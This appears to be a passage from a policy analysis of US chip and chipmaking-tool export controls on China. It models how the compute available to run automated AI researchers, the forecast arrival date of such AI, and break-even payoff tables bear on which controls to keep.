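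The compute gap has also grown recently. Grunewald estimates that a change in chip supply takes 12 to 30 months to affect the models a lab trains, so the Chinese models of 2026 mostly reflect chips bought or rented in 2024 and 2025. The H20 ban of April 2025 and the November 2026 rule have had little or no time to affect them. Triolo told Lin that 2027 will be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western labs. If Chinese labs are still only seven months behind at the end of 2028, with a share of compute as low as in the tight-controls column, IFP's curve will have been a poor guide.

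## Why total inference compute could decide the outcome once AI does AI research

The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs, yet Chinese models are only about seven months behind. One reason is that people still direct AI research, and China has plenty of good researchers. If AI systems took over the work, the number of researchers a country had would depend on how many chips it had to run them on.

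### Copies as researchers

Once a developer has trained a model that can do research, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. The size of the workforce is

copies = compute × share used for research ÷ compute per copy

The compute per copy depends on the size of the model, how fast it works and how many copies share a chip. Suppose country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and country B has 1 million. Both use 10 percent of their compute to run AI researchers, and each copy takes up half an H100. Then

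- A: 10 million × 10% ÷ 0.5 = 2 million copies
- B: 1 million × 10% ÷ 0.5 = 200,000 copies

These numbers are invented, but the ten-to-one ratio is roughly what the United States and China would have in 2028 if China reached the 7 percent of world compute projected above with licensed H200 sales and the United States kept its 72 percent.

| Change | A's copies | B's copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
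| Equal models | 2 million | 200,000 | 10 to 1 |
| B's model needs half the compute per copy | 2 million | 400,000 | 5 to 1 |
| A's model needs half the compute per copy | 4 million | 200,000 | 20 to 1 |
| Equal models, but B uses half its compute for research | 2 million | 1 million | 2 to 1 |

Copies can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so A's two million would work as many hours as more than eight million people. For comparison, Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026.

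The last row of the table shows a weakness in the argument. Most chips serve customers, and American companies have far more customers. A government that treated AI research as an emergency could move chips from shopping and video to research, and Beijing might find that easier than Washington would. But China can do this only once, and the United States could respond by doing the same.

### One large training run or many copies

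A country with few chips can still train an excellent model by putting most of them into one run. Suppose a leading model takes 100,000 chips for three months. A country with 200,000 chips and a country with 2 million can both train it, but the second can then run ten times as many copies. Comparing their largest training runs would make the two countries look equal.

Final training runs already use only a small share of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that they took 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a released model, and the ratios for Chinese companies look similar. The paper also quotes OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own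 staff had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, but it must have been below 1 percent.

A training run needs one big cluster, but copies of a finished model can work in separate buildings and send each other text. Old or scattered chips are therefore much more useful for running AI researchers than for training them, though three limits apply.

One limit is memory. A model with three trillion weights, about the size of Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5, takes up 3 terabytes if each weight takes one byte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 38 of them, or five eight-chip servers. A B300 holds 288 gigabytes, so 11 would be enough. A company using graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each would need 125.

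Networking also becomes a limit once a model is spread over several servers, because the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token, and links between servers are much slower than links inside one. A model a tenth of the size would fit on a single server of H100s and avoid the problem, so a developer with old chips has a reason to make its research models small.

The remaining limit is power. Nvidia's A100 draws up to 400 watts and the B300 up to 1,400, but the B300 has more than 11 times the TPP, so it does about three times as much arithmetic for the same electricity. Where power is scarce, as it is for many American data centres, operators have good reason to scrap A100s early. If Huang is right that China has empty data centres with power already connected, Chinese companies can keep theirs.

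### Experiments also need chips

Copies of an AI can propose ideas and write code, but testing those ideas means training models, which also takes compute. Critics of the idea that AI research will suddenly accelerate say that a developer with a fixed number of chips would soon have more AI researchers than experiments for them to run.

Epoch AI made this objection with a formula that economists use for factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note that argues against the objection, applies the formula to AI research:

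pace = [½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is the compute available for experiments and L is the amount of AI labour, and both equal 1 at the start. The exponent ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is zero, the formula turns into the square root of E × L, and more labour always helps. If ρ is negative, each needs the other, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ) however many researchers there are. With ρ at −0.4 and ten times the labour:

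(½ + ½ × 10^−0.4)^(−2.5) = (½ + ½ × 0.398)^(−2.5) = 2.4

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research works like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed it up by less than a factor of six.

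People usually raise this as an objection to an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI systems building better AI systems. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that total compute decides who leads. Country A has ten times B's compute for experiments and ten times its copies, so this formula gives A ten times B's pace, whatever ρ is. Suppose B then finds a way to run each copy on a tenth of the compute. B would have as many researchers as A, but with ρ at −0.4 its pace would rise only to 2.4 times what it was, and A would still be four times as fast. The harder it is to replace experiments with thinking, the less a country short of chips can make up with more efficient software.

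Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because economists mostly measured it in industries where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two. Nobody has tested the formula over factors of a thousand. Those studies also looked at the effect of adding workers, not at workers who became smarter or thought faster. A sixfold limit on the speed-up seems too low to Forethought, since unlimited labour could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop the hopeless ones early and improve every other part of the system.

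Forethought's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only as a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Over the past decade, the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that the world could run has fallen, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Progress did not slow down, which is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count. If Forethought is right, B's efficiency gains would let it run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If both needed a tenth of the compute, B would draw level with A.

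Nobody has a good estimate of ρ, which measures how well labour can replace experimental compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe one inconclusive attempt to measure it and propose an experiment in which labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Forethought itself estimates only a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

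There is also some evidence that better algorithms pay off mainly for developers with large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and improving it further does nothing. A country with a T of 100 can keep gaining until capability reaches 10,000. The real limit is surely less strict. But to the extent that it resembles this one, the size of the largest training run would matter again, because a country with few chips could have excellent automated researchers and be unable to use much of what they found.

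### Limits on working in parallel

Ten times as many researchers might not make progress ten times as fast, even with ten times the chips for experiments. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argues that such limits could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research.

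This objection weakens the compute argument more than the shortage of experiments does, because extra chips don't solve it. If the pace of research rose only with the square root of total effort, A's tenfold advantage would make its research only about three times as fast as B's. B could narrow the gap further if its researchers pooled their results while A's worked for competing companies that kept their results secret.

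Even so, a smaller advantage in pace can mean a long lead. In the simplest economic model of research, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and the level of technology a country reaches depends on its research effort. If effort grows at the same rate in both countries, B is always where A was when A's effort was the size of B's today. With effort tripling every year, which is about what Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent years, a tenfold gap is worth

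ln(10) ÷ ln(3) = 2.1 years

That is seven to eight months per doubling of the gap, more than twice the Institute for Progress's figure. The calculation assumes that B learns nothing from A, which has never been true in AI.

### Ideas that spread and models that differ

If A's two million copies discover a better way to train models, B only needs to find out what it is. Chinese labs have long learned from American ones in this way, and B has more to copy as A does more research. B's small workforce could concentrate on reproducing A's best results, which takes much less work than finding them.

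But automated research may be easier to keep secret. The models doing it can stay inside the company, where competitors can't send them millions of questions, and unlike human researchers, they don't leave to join a rival. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. The company also withheld its account of what was making its research faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

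Quality can also make up for quantity. Cunningham and colleagues count effective researchers as

effective researchers = inference compute × (capability)^γ

Capability here is the exponential of a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. With γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, each extra point on the index is equivalent to about 16 to 35 percent more compute. To make up for a tenfold disadvantage in chips, B's model would need to score 8 to 15 points higher than A's. Leading models have gained about 14 points a year, so B would need to be roughly 7 to 13 months ahead.

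Chinese models are about seven months behind, which is 8 points on the same numbers. A given number of chips would then do three to 12 times as much research running an American model as running a Chinese one. Someone who believes model quality matters more than the number of chips should therefore worry more about the lag in Chinese models, and should want to stop distillation first. But the estimate of γ is shaky because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and because it is based on benchmark performance, which may be a poor guide to whether a model has good research ideas.

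### How much research AI does now

The workforce formula does not yet describe any real lab, because people still choose the projects and supervise the work. In the most detailed figures published so far, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which Epoch AI designed, "leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least did large parts under close direction. None of the work reached the top of the scale, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

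According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the rating. Anthropic calls the index a prototype, and a share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the rest would still take people as long as before.

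Anthropic's estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). When it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, it estimated the speedup at 1.5 times or more, and it later raised the estimate to 1.7 with the smaller model Haiku 5.5.

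In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks with access to internal data and staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, though it was very unsure of that number (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

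METR's "twice" and Anthropic's "not yet twice" are closer than they sound, because they use different baselines. METR compares the current pace of research with the past pace, while in August Anthropic compared it with the pace of the same research without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be making research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

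METR's finding has important weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small.

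### When the feedback sustains itself

If AI research speeds up AI research, an early lead could keep growing. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Cunningham and colleagues put this condition at the centre of their paper, and their numbers allow a rough check:

1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points.
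2. Doubling research effort has historically gone with a doubling of algorithmic efficiency.
3. The process therefore sustains itself, without more chips or people, if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort. That requires about 15 percent more effort per point.

The researchers based the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent (ln 4 ÷ 16). At that rate, doubling efficiency adds only about 48 percent to research effort, and each round of improvement is smaller than the last. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the process further below the threshold, but they also think the return per point has been rising.

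The newer polls at Anthropic suggest the threshold might be close. Staff reported twice as much productivity with the latest internal model as they had with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If both reports were accurate and research sped up as much as the staff did, the step from Mythos 5 to the new model would pass the threshold unless the new model scored more than about 4.5 points higher. Both conditions are doubtful, because people overestimate such gains and researchers also have to wait for experiments.

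Forecasters read the same evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already reached what its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor unaided, less than a year away. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research, though they assumed compute was not a hard bottleneck. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that the available evidence is not enough to forecast any of this, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

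Below the threshold, a country with a tenth of the compute stays behind by a roughly steady amount of time. Above it, the leader speeds up first and the gap widens, at least until something else runs short. The argument that a lead of a few months is decisive therefore depends on the threshold as well as the number of chips. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

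### Chips on short timelines

If AI takes over AI research by about 2028, export controls matter mostly because they limit how many chips China has by then. In the projection above, tight controls leave China with 3.1 percent of world compute in 2028 and the United States with 72 percent, a ratio of 23 to 1. If Nvidia sells H200s under licence, the ratio falls to 10 to 1, and China could run more than twice as many AI researchers.

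Because the H200 has faster memory than the H100, 4.5 million H200s a year could run as many copies of an AI model as about 6.4 million H100s when memory bandwidth limits inference.

A limit on the performance of each chip does little to restrict total inference compute, because H20s and graphics cards that fall just below it add directly to the number of AI copies that can run, even though they count for little in a comparison of training clusters. Anyone persuaded by the workforce argument should care more about limits on totals, such as the cap on rented compute in the November 2026 rule and the controls on HBM, which restrict how many useful chips Huawei can make. The volume condition on H200 sales also limits totals, but loosely, since it would allow a ratio of two to one for that chip.

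Export controls that stopped chip deliveries to China a year before AI could do AI research would come too late to affect the training of the first model able to do it, but they would still limit how many copies China could run. However, chips already in China could keep running copies for years after becoming too slow for leading training runs.

### Factories on long timelines

If AI takes over research only in the 2040s, nearly every chip that matters will come from a factory that has not been built yet. If the controls have a crossover date, after which China has more chips than it would have had without them, they could also give China more AI researchers. By the same formula, 20 percent more chips in 2040 would mean 20 percent more AI researchers. The workforce argument makes each country's stock of chips when AI takes over research more important, whichever country the controls have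 helped by then.

Research on chips and factories may also matter more over that period. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes an acceleration in software alone from one in which AI also improves chip technology and builds more chips. They expect the first to concentrate power in one country or company, and the second to spread it over many countries and industries. The early arrival of AI that does AI research would favour the United States, which already has the most chips. A slower arrival would give a country with a large industrial base time to use its AI researchers on lithography and memory.

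AI researchers working on chipmaking equipment would face a tighter bottleneck than those working on software. A million copies can suggest designs for the mirrors of an EUV machine, but a workshop has to polish and test each mirror, and more chips won't speed that up. China's workshops and engineers might therefore matter as much as its compute for this work, and export controls on components and servicing would still slow it down.

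## Choosing a policy when the arrival date is unknown

The Bureau of Industry and Security has to decide which chips and chipmaking machines China may buy without knowing whether AI will take over AI research in 2027 or in the 2040s. It can still choose sensibly if it has a rough idea of how likely each date is and how much harm a mistake in either direction would do.

### Forecasts and the events they date

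In November 2026 the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

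The AI Futures Project did not expect the speed-up it now infers from METR's figures. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, which could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model then gave the speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting, but he would still be surprised if nothing close to an automated researcher existed by the end of 2028.

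Other forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are predicting different events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports that the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. Lee contrasts the panel's detailed definition of AGI with the investor Nathan Benaich's October prediction of "AGI 2027", which did not define the term.

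Forecasts of AI's arrival can depend on how people define it. In an AI Impacts survey described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and even odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

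| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI researcher better than the best human team | Somewhat under 50 percent in 2027 |
| Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, via the magazine Inc. Russia, November 2026 | AGI | 65 percent by 2028, up from 50 |
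| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Even odds by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, via Lee, spring 2026 | AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times a person's cost | Median 2050 |

The arrival of AI that can work as a researcher is probably the most relevant milestone for export controls, because from then on a country's chips determine how many such researchers it has. Forecasts of full automation are for a later milestone that needs far more chips. Some of the forecast dates also fall before China's expected catch-up in chipmaking, which Wildeford puts after 2035, and others fall after it.

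Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But a forecaster who underestimated 18 months of progress could still be right about 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel before METR's report came out.

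That report is also weaker evidence than the reaction to it suggests, and not only because of Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI published richer data later that month and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap comes from whose speed sets the task length, since METR uses a generally skilled programmer and an expert can be up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which is large but only about two doublings.

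### A break-even test

Suppose the controls gain the United States an amount G if transformative AI arrives before the crossover date, and cost it an amount L if AI arrives afterwards. If p is the chance of the earlier arrival, the controls are worth, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L

This is more than zero when

p > L ÷ (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the controls are worthwhile only if AI has a better than even chance of arriving before the crossover date. The required chance falls to 25 percent if G is three times L and rises to 75 percent if L is three times G.

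Most forecasters publish a median, but the test needs the chance of arrival by a particular year. The simplest conversion assumes that the chance is the same every year. If the crossover is c years away and the median is m years away, then

p = 1 − 2^(−c ÷ m)

The table counts from the start of 2027 and uses crossover dates of 2032 and 2040. The 2032 date is early given how far behind Chinese factories are. The 2029 median is a little later than the AI Futures Project's, and the other two medians come from the AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute surveys. The "undecided" rows weight 2029 and 2050 equally. G and L are invented and use the same arbitrary unit.

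| Median arrival | Crossover | Chance AI arrives first | G = 30, L = 10 (needs 25%) | G = L (needs 50%) | G = 10, L = 30 (needs 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2032 | 82% | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2029 | 2040 | 99% | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Undecided | 2032 | 48% | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Undecided | 2040 | 66% | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| 2042 | 2032 | 21% | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 2042 | 2040 | 45% | Keep | Drop | Drop |
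| 2050 | 2032 | 14% | Drop | Drop | Drop |
| 2050 | 2040 | 32% | Keep | Drop | Drop |

The arrival date matters most. Moving its median from 2029 to 2050 lowers the chance by about 67 percentage points, while moving the crossover by eight years changes it by 17 to 24. The ratio of G to L comes second, since changing it from 3:1 to 1:3 raises the required chance by 50 points. The date when Huawei catches up is therefore the least important of the three inputs, except for people who are undecided about AI or expect it late.

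Choosing a large enough G also makes the arrival date irrelevant. If losing the race to powerful AI is ten times as bad as losing the chip market, the controls need only a 9 percent chance of early arrival, and they pass in every row. Amodei's supporters reason roughly this way, but a rare disaster can also count against the controls. If the controls add a 2 percent chance of a war over Taiwan, with a loss of 500 units, their expected value falls by 10 regardless of when AI arrives. In the column where G was 30, the required chance of early arrival then rises from 25 to 50 percent.

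The test also counts every early arrival in the controls' favor, even one too soon for them to matter. With Grunewald's lags, a ban on chipmaking tools imposed in 2027 would begin to affect Chinese AI around 2032. Someone whose median arrival date is 2029 thinks there is only an 18 percent chance that AI will arrive after 2032. For this person, new tool controls are nearly worthless, though existing ones are not.

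### Chips, tools, both or neither

The chip ban and the tool ban have different crossover dates. The chip ban begins to backfire when Chinese factories can turn the extra demand into good chips, while the tool ban backfires only if Chinese toolmakers end up better than they would have been without it.

The next table gives each policy an invented payoff for three periods of arrival, compared with having no controls:

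| Policy | AI arrives before 2032 | 2032 to 2039 | 2040 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +10 | +4 | −4 |
| Chips only | +6 | −4 | −8 |
| Tools only | +1 | +5 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A chip ban alone does worse in every period than both bans together, because SMIC could buy the machines to make the chips Nvidia is barred from selling. A tool ban alone gains almost nothing before 2032, because China could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted. After 2040, a tool ban alone does better than both bans together, if Thompson is right that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia and TSMC would have given SMIC less business.

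The average value of each policy is the sum of its payoffs, weighted by the chance of each period. For the undecided person, both bans together have an average value of 0.48 × 10 + 0.18 × 4 − 0.34 × 4 ≈ 4.2.

| Median arrival | Chance of each period | Both | Chips only | Tools only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 82%, 17%, 1% | **8.8** | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Undecided | 48%, 18%, 34% | **4.2** | −0.6 | 2.1 | 0 |
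| 2042 | 21%, 24%, 55% | 0.9 | −4.1 | **2.5** | 0 |
| 2050 | 14%, 18%, 68% | −0.6 | −5.3 | **2.4** | 0 |

With these payoffs, the tool ban is worth having on any timeline. Adding the chip ban gains 9 if AI arrives before 2032 and loses up to 6 if it arrives later. By the break-even formula, adding it is worthwhile if the chance of arrival before 2032 is above 40 percent, and a smaller loss would lower that threshold.

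The result depends heavily on the assumption that the tool ban still helps a little after 2040. If Chinese toolmakers benefited from the ban as much as Triolo fears, and the last column were 5 points lower for both policies that include it, having no controls would be best for people who expect AI in 2042 or 2050. The undecided person would still want both kinds of control. Dropping all controls therefore makes sense only if AI arrives late and the tool ban backfires. There is little evidence that the ban backfires, since the controls seem to have sped up Chinese toolmaking by only a year or two, and in the easier tools.

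In January 2026, Washington made H200 sales possible, moving from a ban on both chips and chipmaking tools towards a ban on tools only. Thompson's version of the tools-only policy also requires tighter tool controls, which Washington did not impose. The November rule on rented computing power moved it back towards banning both.

### What easing the controls cannot undo

The calculations so far treat each policy as permanent, but the government can revise it. With a crossover in 2032 and G and L both equal to 10, a permanent ban narrowly fails the test for the undecided person. It needs a 50 percent chance that AI arrives before the crossover, and this person puts the chance at 48 percent. Suppose instead that the damage builds up by one unit a year, and the government lifts the ban at the start of 2030 if AI hasn't arrived. The loss is then only 3, so the ban needs a 23 percent chance that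 AI arrives before 2030. The undecided person puts that chance at 37 percent, so the temporary ban passes.

This works only if lifting the ban stops the damage, and the H200 case suggests it stops only part of it. Washington approved the sales, but in November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing would probably have let in far more in 2022.

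If the controls have already done most of their harm, that harm should no longer count in the decision. The decision should depend on how much another year of controls adds to L, which may be little while Beijing itself is limiting purchases. Someone who thinks the 2022 chip ban was a mistake can therefore consistently support keeping it in 2026. Loosening controls by mistake is also hard to undo, because chips already sold to China can keep running models for years, and a lithography machine lasts for decades. A government that expects to learn more about AI soon should therefore be most reluctant to sell lithography machines, since it can't take them back.

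For both short and long timelines, ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* recommends flexible controls, clear measures of whether they are working, and regular reassessment. This advice is sound but incomplete.

But frequent changes cause problems. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries. Controls on chipmaking tools depend on these partners, so Washington can't relax and restore them as easily as it can a chip licence. Reversals also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when Nvidia's chips are legal, because it is risky to plan years ahead around a supplier that Washington may soon cut off.

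Tightening chip controls takes effect faster than easing them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays that within two weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had also stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The investment bank Jefferies expected the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops H200 chip sales in China*, though Nvidia said demand elsewhere would make up for it. A government can therefore wait for evidence before tightening chip controls, but not before tightening tool controls, which take years to work. It also can't count on easing controls to win back the Chinese market.

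### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, who announced the policy behind the 2022 controls, has since written about how to choose a strategy without betting on one forecast. His co-author is Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the government. Their article for *Foreign Affairs*, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), starts from three questions:

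- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive at some tasks, poor at others, and limited for an extended period?
- Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and costly?
- Is China racing to build the best models, or is it concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances later?

Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. Export controls come up in four of them, the four in which China is racing.

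| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice on export controls, or the main task where they don't come up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as the government can enforce them, at every layer of the chip supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect weights, compute and talent; use the lead to develop AI more carefully |
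| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useful for buying time if China catches up by copying; nearly useless if it has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to build defences, or hold back |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Still valuable for slowing China, but they should not get in the way of selling American AI abroad |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Build on a comfortable lead and make AI safe |
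| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American systems |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete to spread American and allied AI |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to test each policy against the world they think most likely, then hedge against the worlds where the United States has the most to lose, such as the first, even if they think those worlds unlikely. They also advise officials to prefer policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed, and to have intelligence agencies watch for signs that the world is changing. For export controls, this advice amounts to the break-even test with a large G, and it favours keeping the controls.

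Brookings used the same framework in February 2026 to argue for looser controls. It considered only the first question, answered that superintelligence was not imminent, and concluded that the case for the strictest controls no longer held. But in the fifth world, where progress is bounded, the controls are still valuable because China is racing and catching up is hard. A plateau in AI would support loosening only if copying were also easy or China weren't racing. Sullivan himself called the decision to sell H200s "nuts".

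### Whether China can copy and whether it is racing

Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months, so breakthroughs in models are fairly easy to copy. But China will need a decade or more to produce as much compute as the United States and its allies, so the evidence on copying fits neither of the two answers. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that software may be easier to copy than hardware, but they treat catching up as one question.

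China's shortage of chips matters most if AI arrives soon. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Even then, chip controls would limit how many copies China could run. If AI is bounded and countries compete over who uses ordinary models most, the shortage would matter less but would still raise China's costs.

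Chatham House, by contrast, argues that better algorithms, smaller models and quick adoption increasingly matter, so China can work around any single point of control, including hardware. It would add limits on who can use AI models and for what, and checks on who rents computing power. These additions are sensible, but they mostly govern American and allied services, so they would do little about a Chinese lab with its own model and enough chips.

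The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed, and much of it is indirect. Chinese companies behave as if they are racing. Zhipu and Moonshot say openly that they aim to match the best American models, and ByteDance and Alibaba asked to buy more than a million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private companies towards the government's goals, including military ones. By his figures, China was a clear second to the United States. It produced 15 notable models in 2024 to America's 40, and had about 15 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 to America's 75 percent.

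The Chinese government's choices look less like a race. It kept most H200s out while Chinese labs were short of training chips, and it told companies to buy Chinese chips that worked less well for them. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would increase China's total compute by about 13 percent, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of that total. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power by 2028 would probably have let them in. Beijing seems to be building an industry for the 2030s, which suggests that it either expects powerful AI later than the AI Futures Project does or doubts that a short lead would matter.

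Other explanations include Beijing's fear of hidden flaws in the chips and a wish to show Washington that it doesn't need them.

Beijing's position can also change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first. The chips in Hong Kong could then cross the border within days, though new factories would take years to build. An American policy that assumes China isn't racing would therefore still have to work after China starts. Of the four policies, only the two with a chip ban would already have limited the number of chips within China's reach.

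### Objections to planning this way

Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of the eight worlds in their matrix. That is too many to plan for, yet eight worlds are also too few to cover the possibilities, since they admit that reality lies between the answers that define each world. Brookings and Sullivan reached opposite conclusions from the same matrix, so it mainly helps people see where they disagree. It also assigns no probabilities to the worlds, and without them the advice to hedge against the worst one can justify almost any export control.

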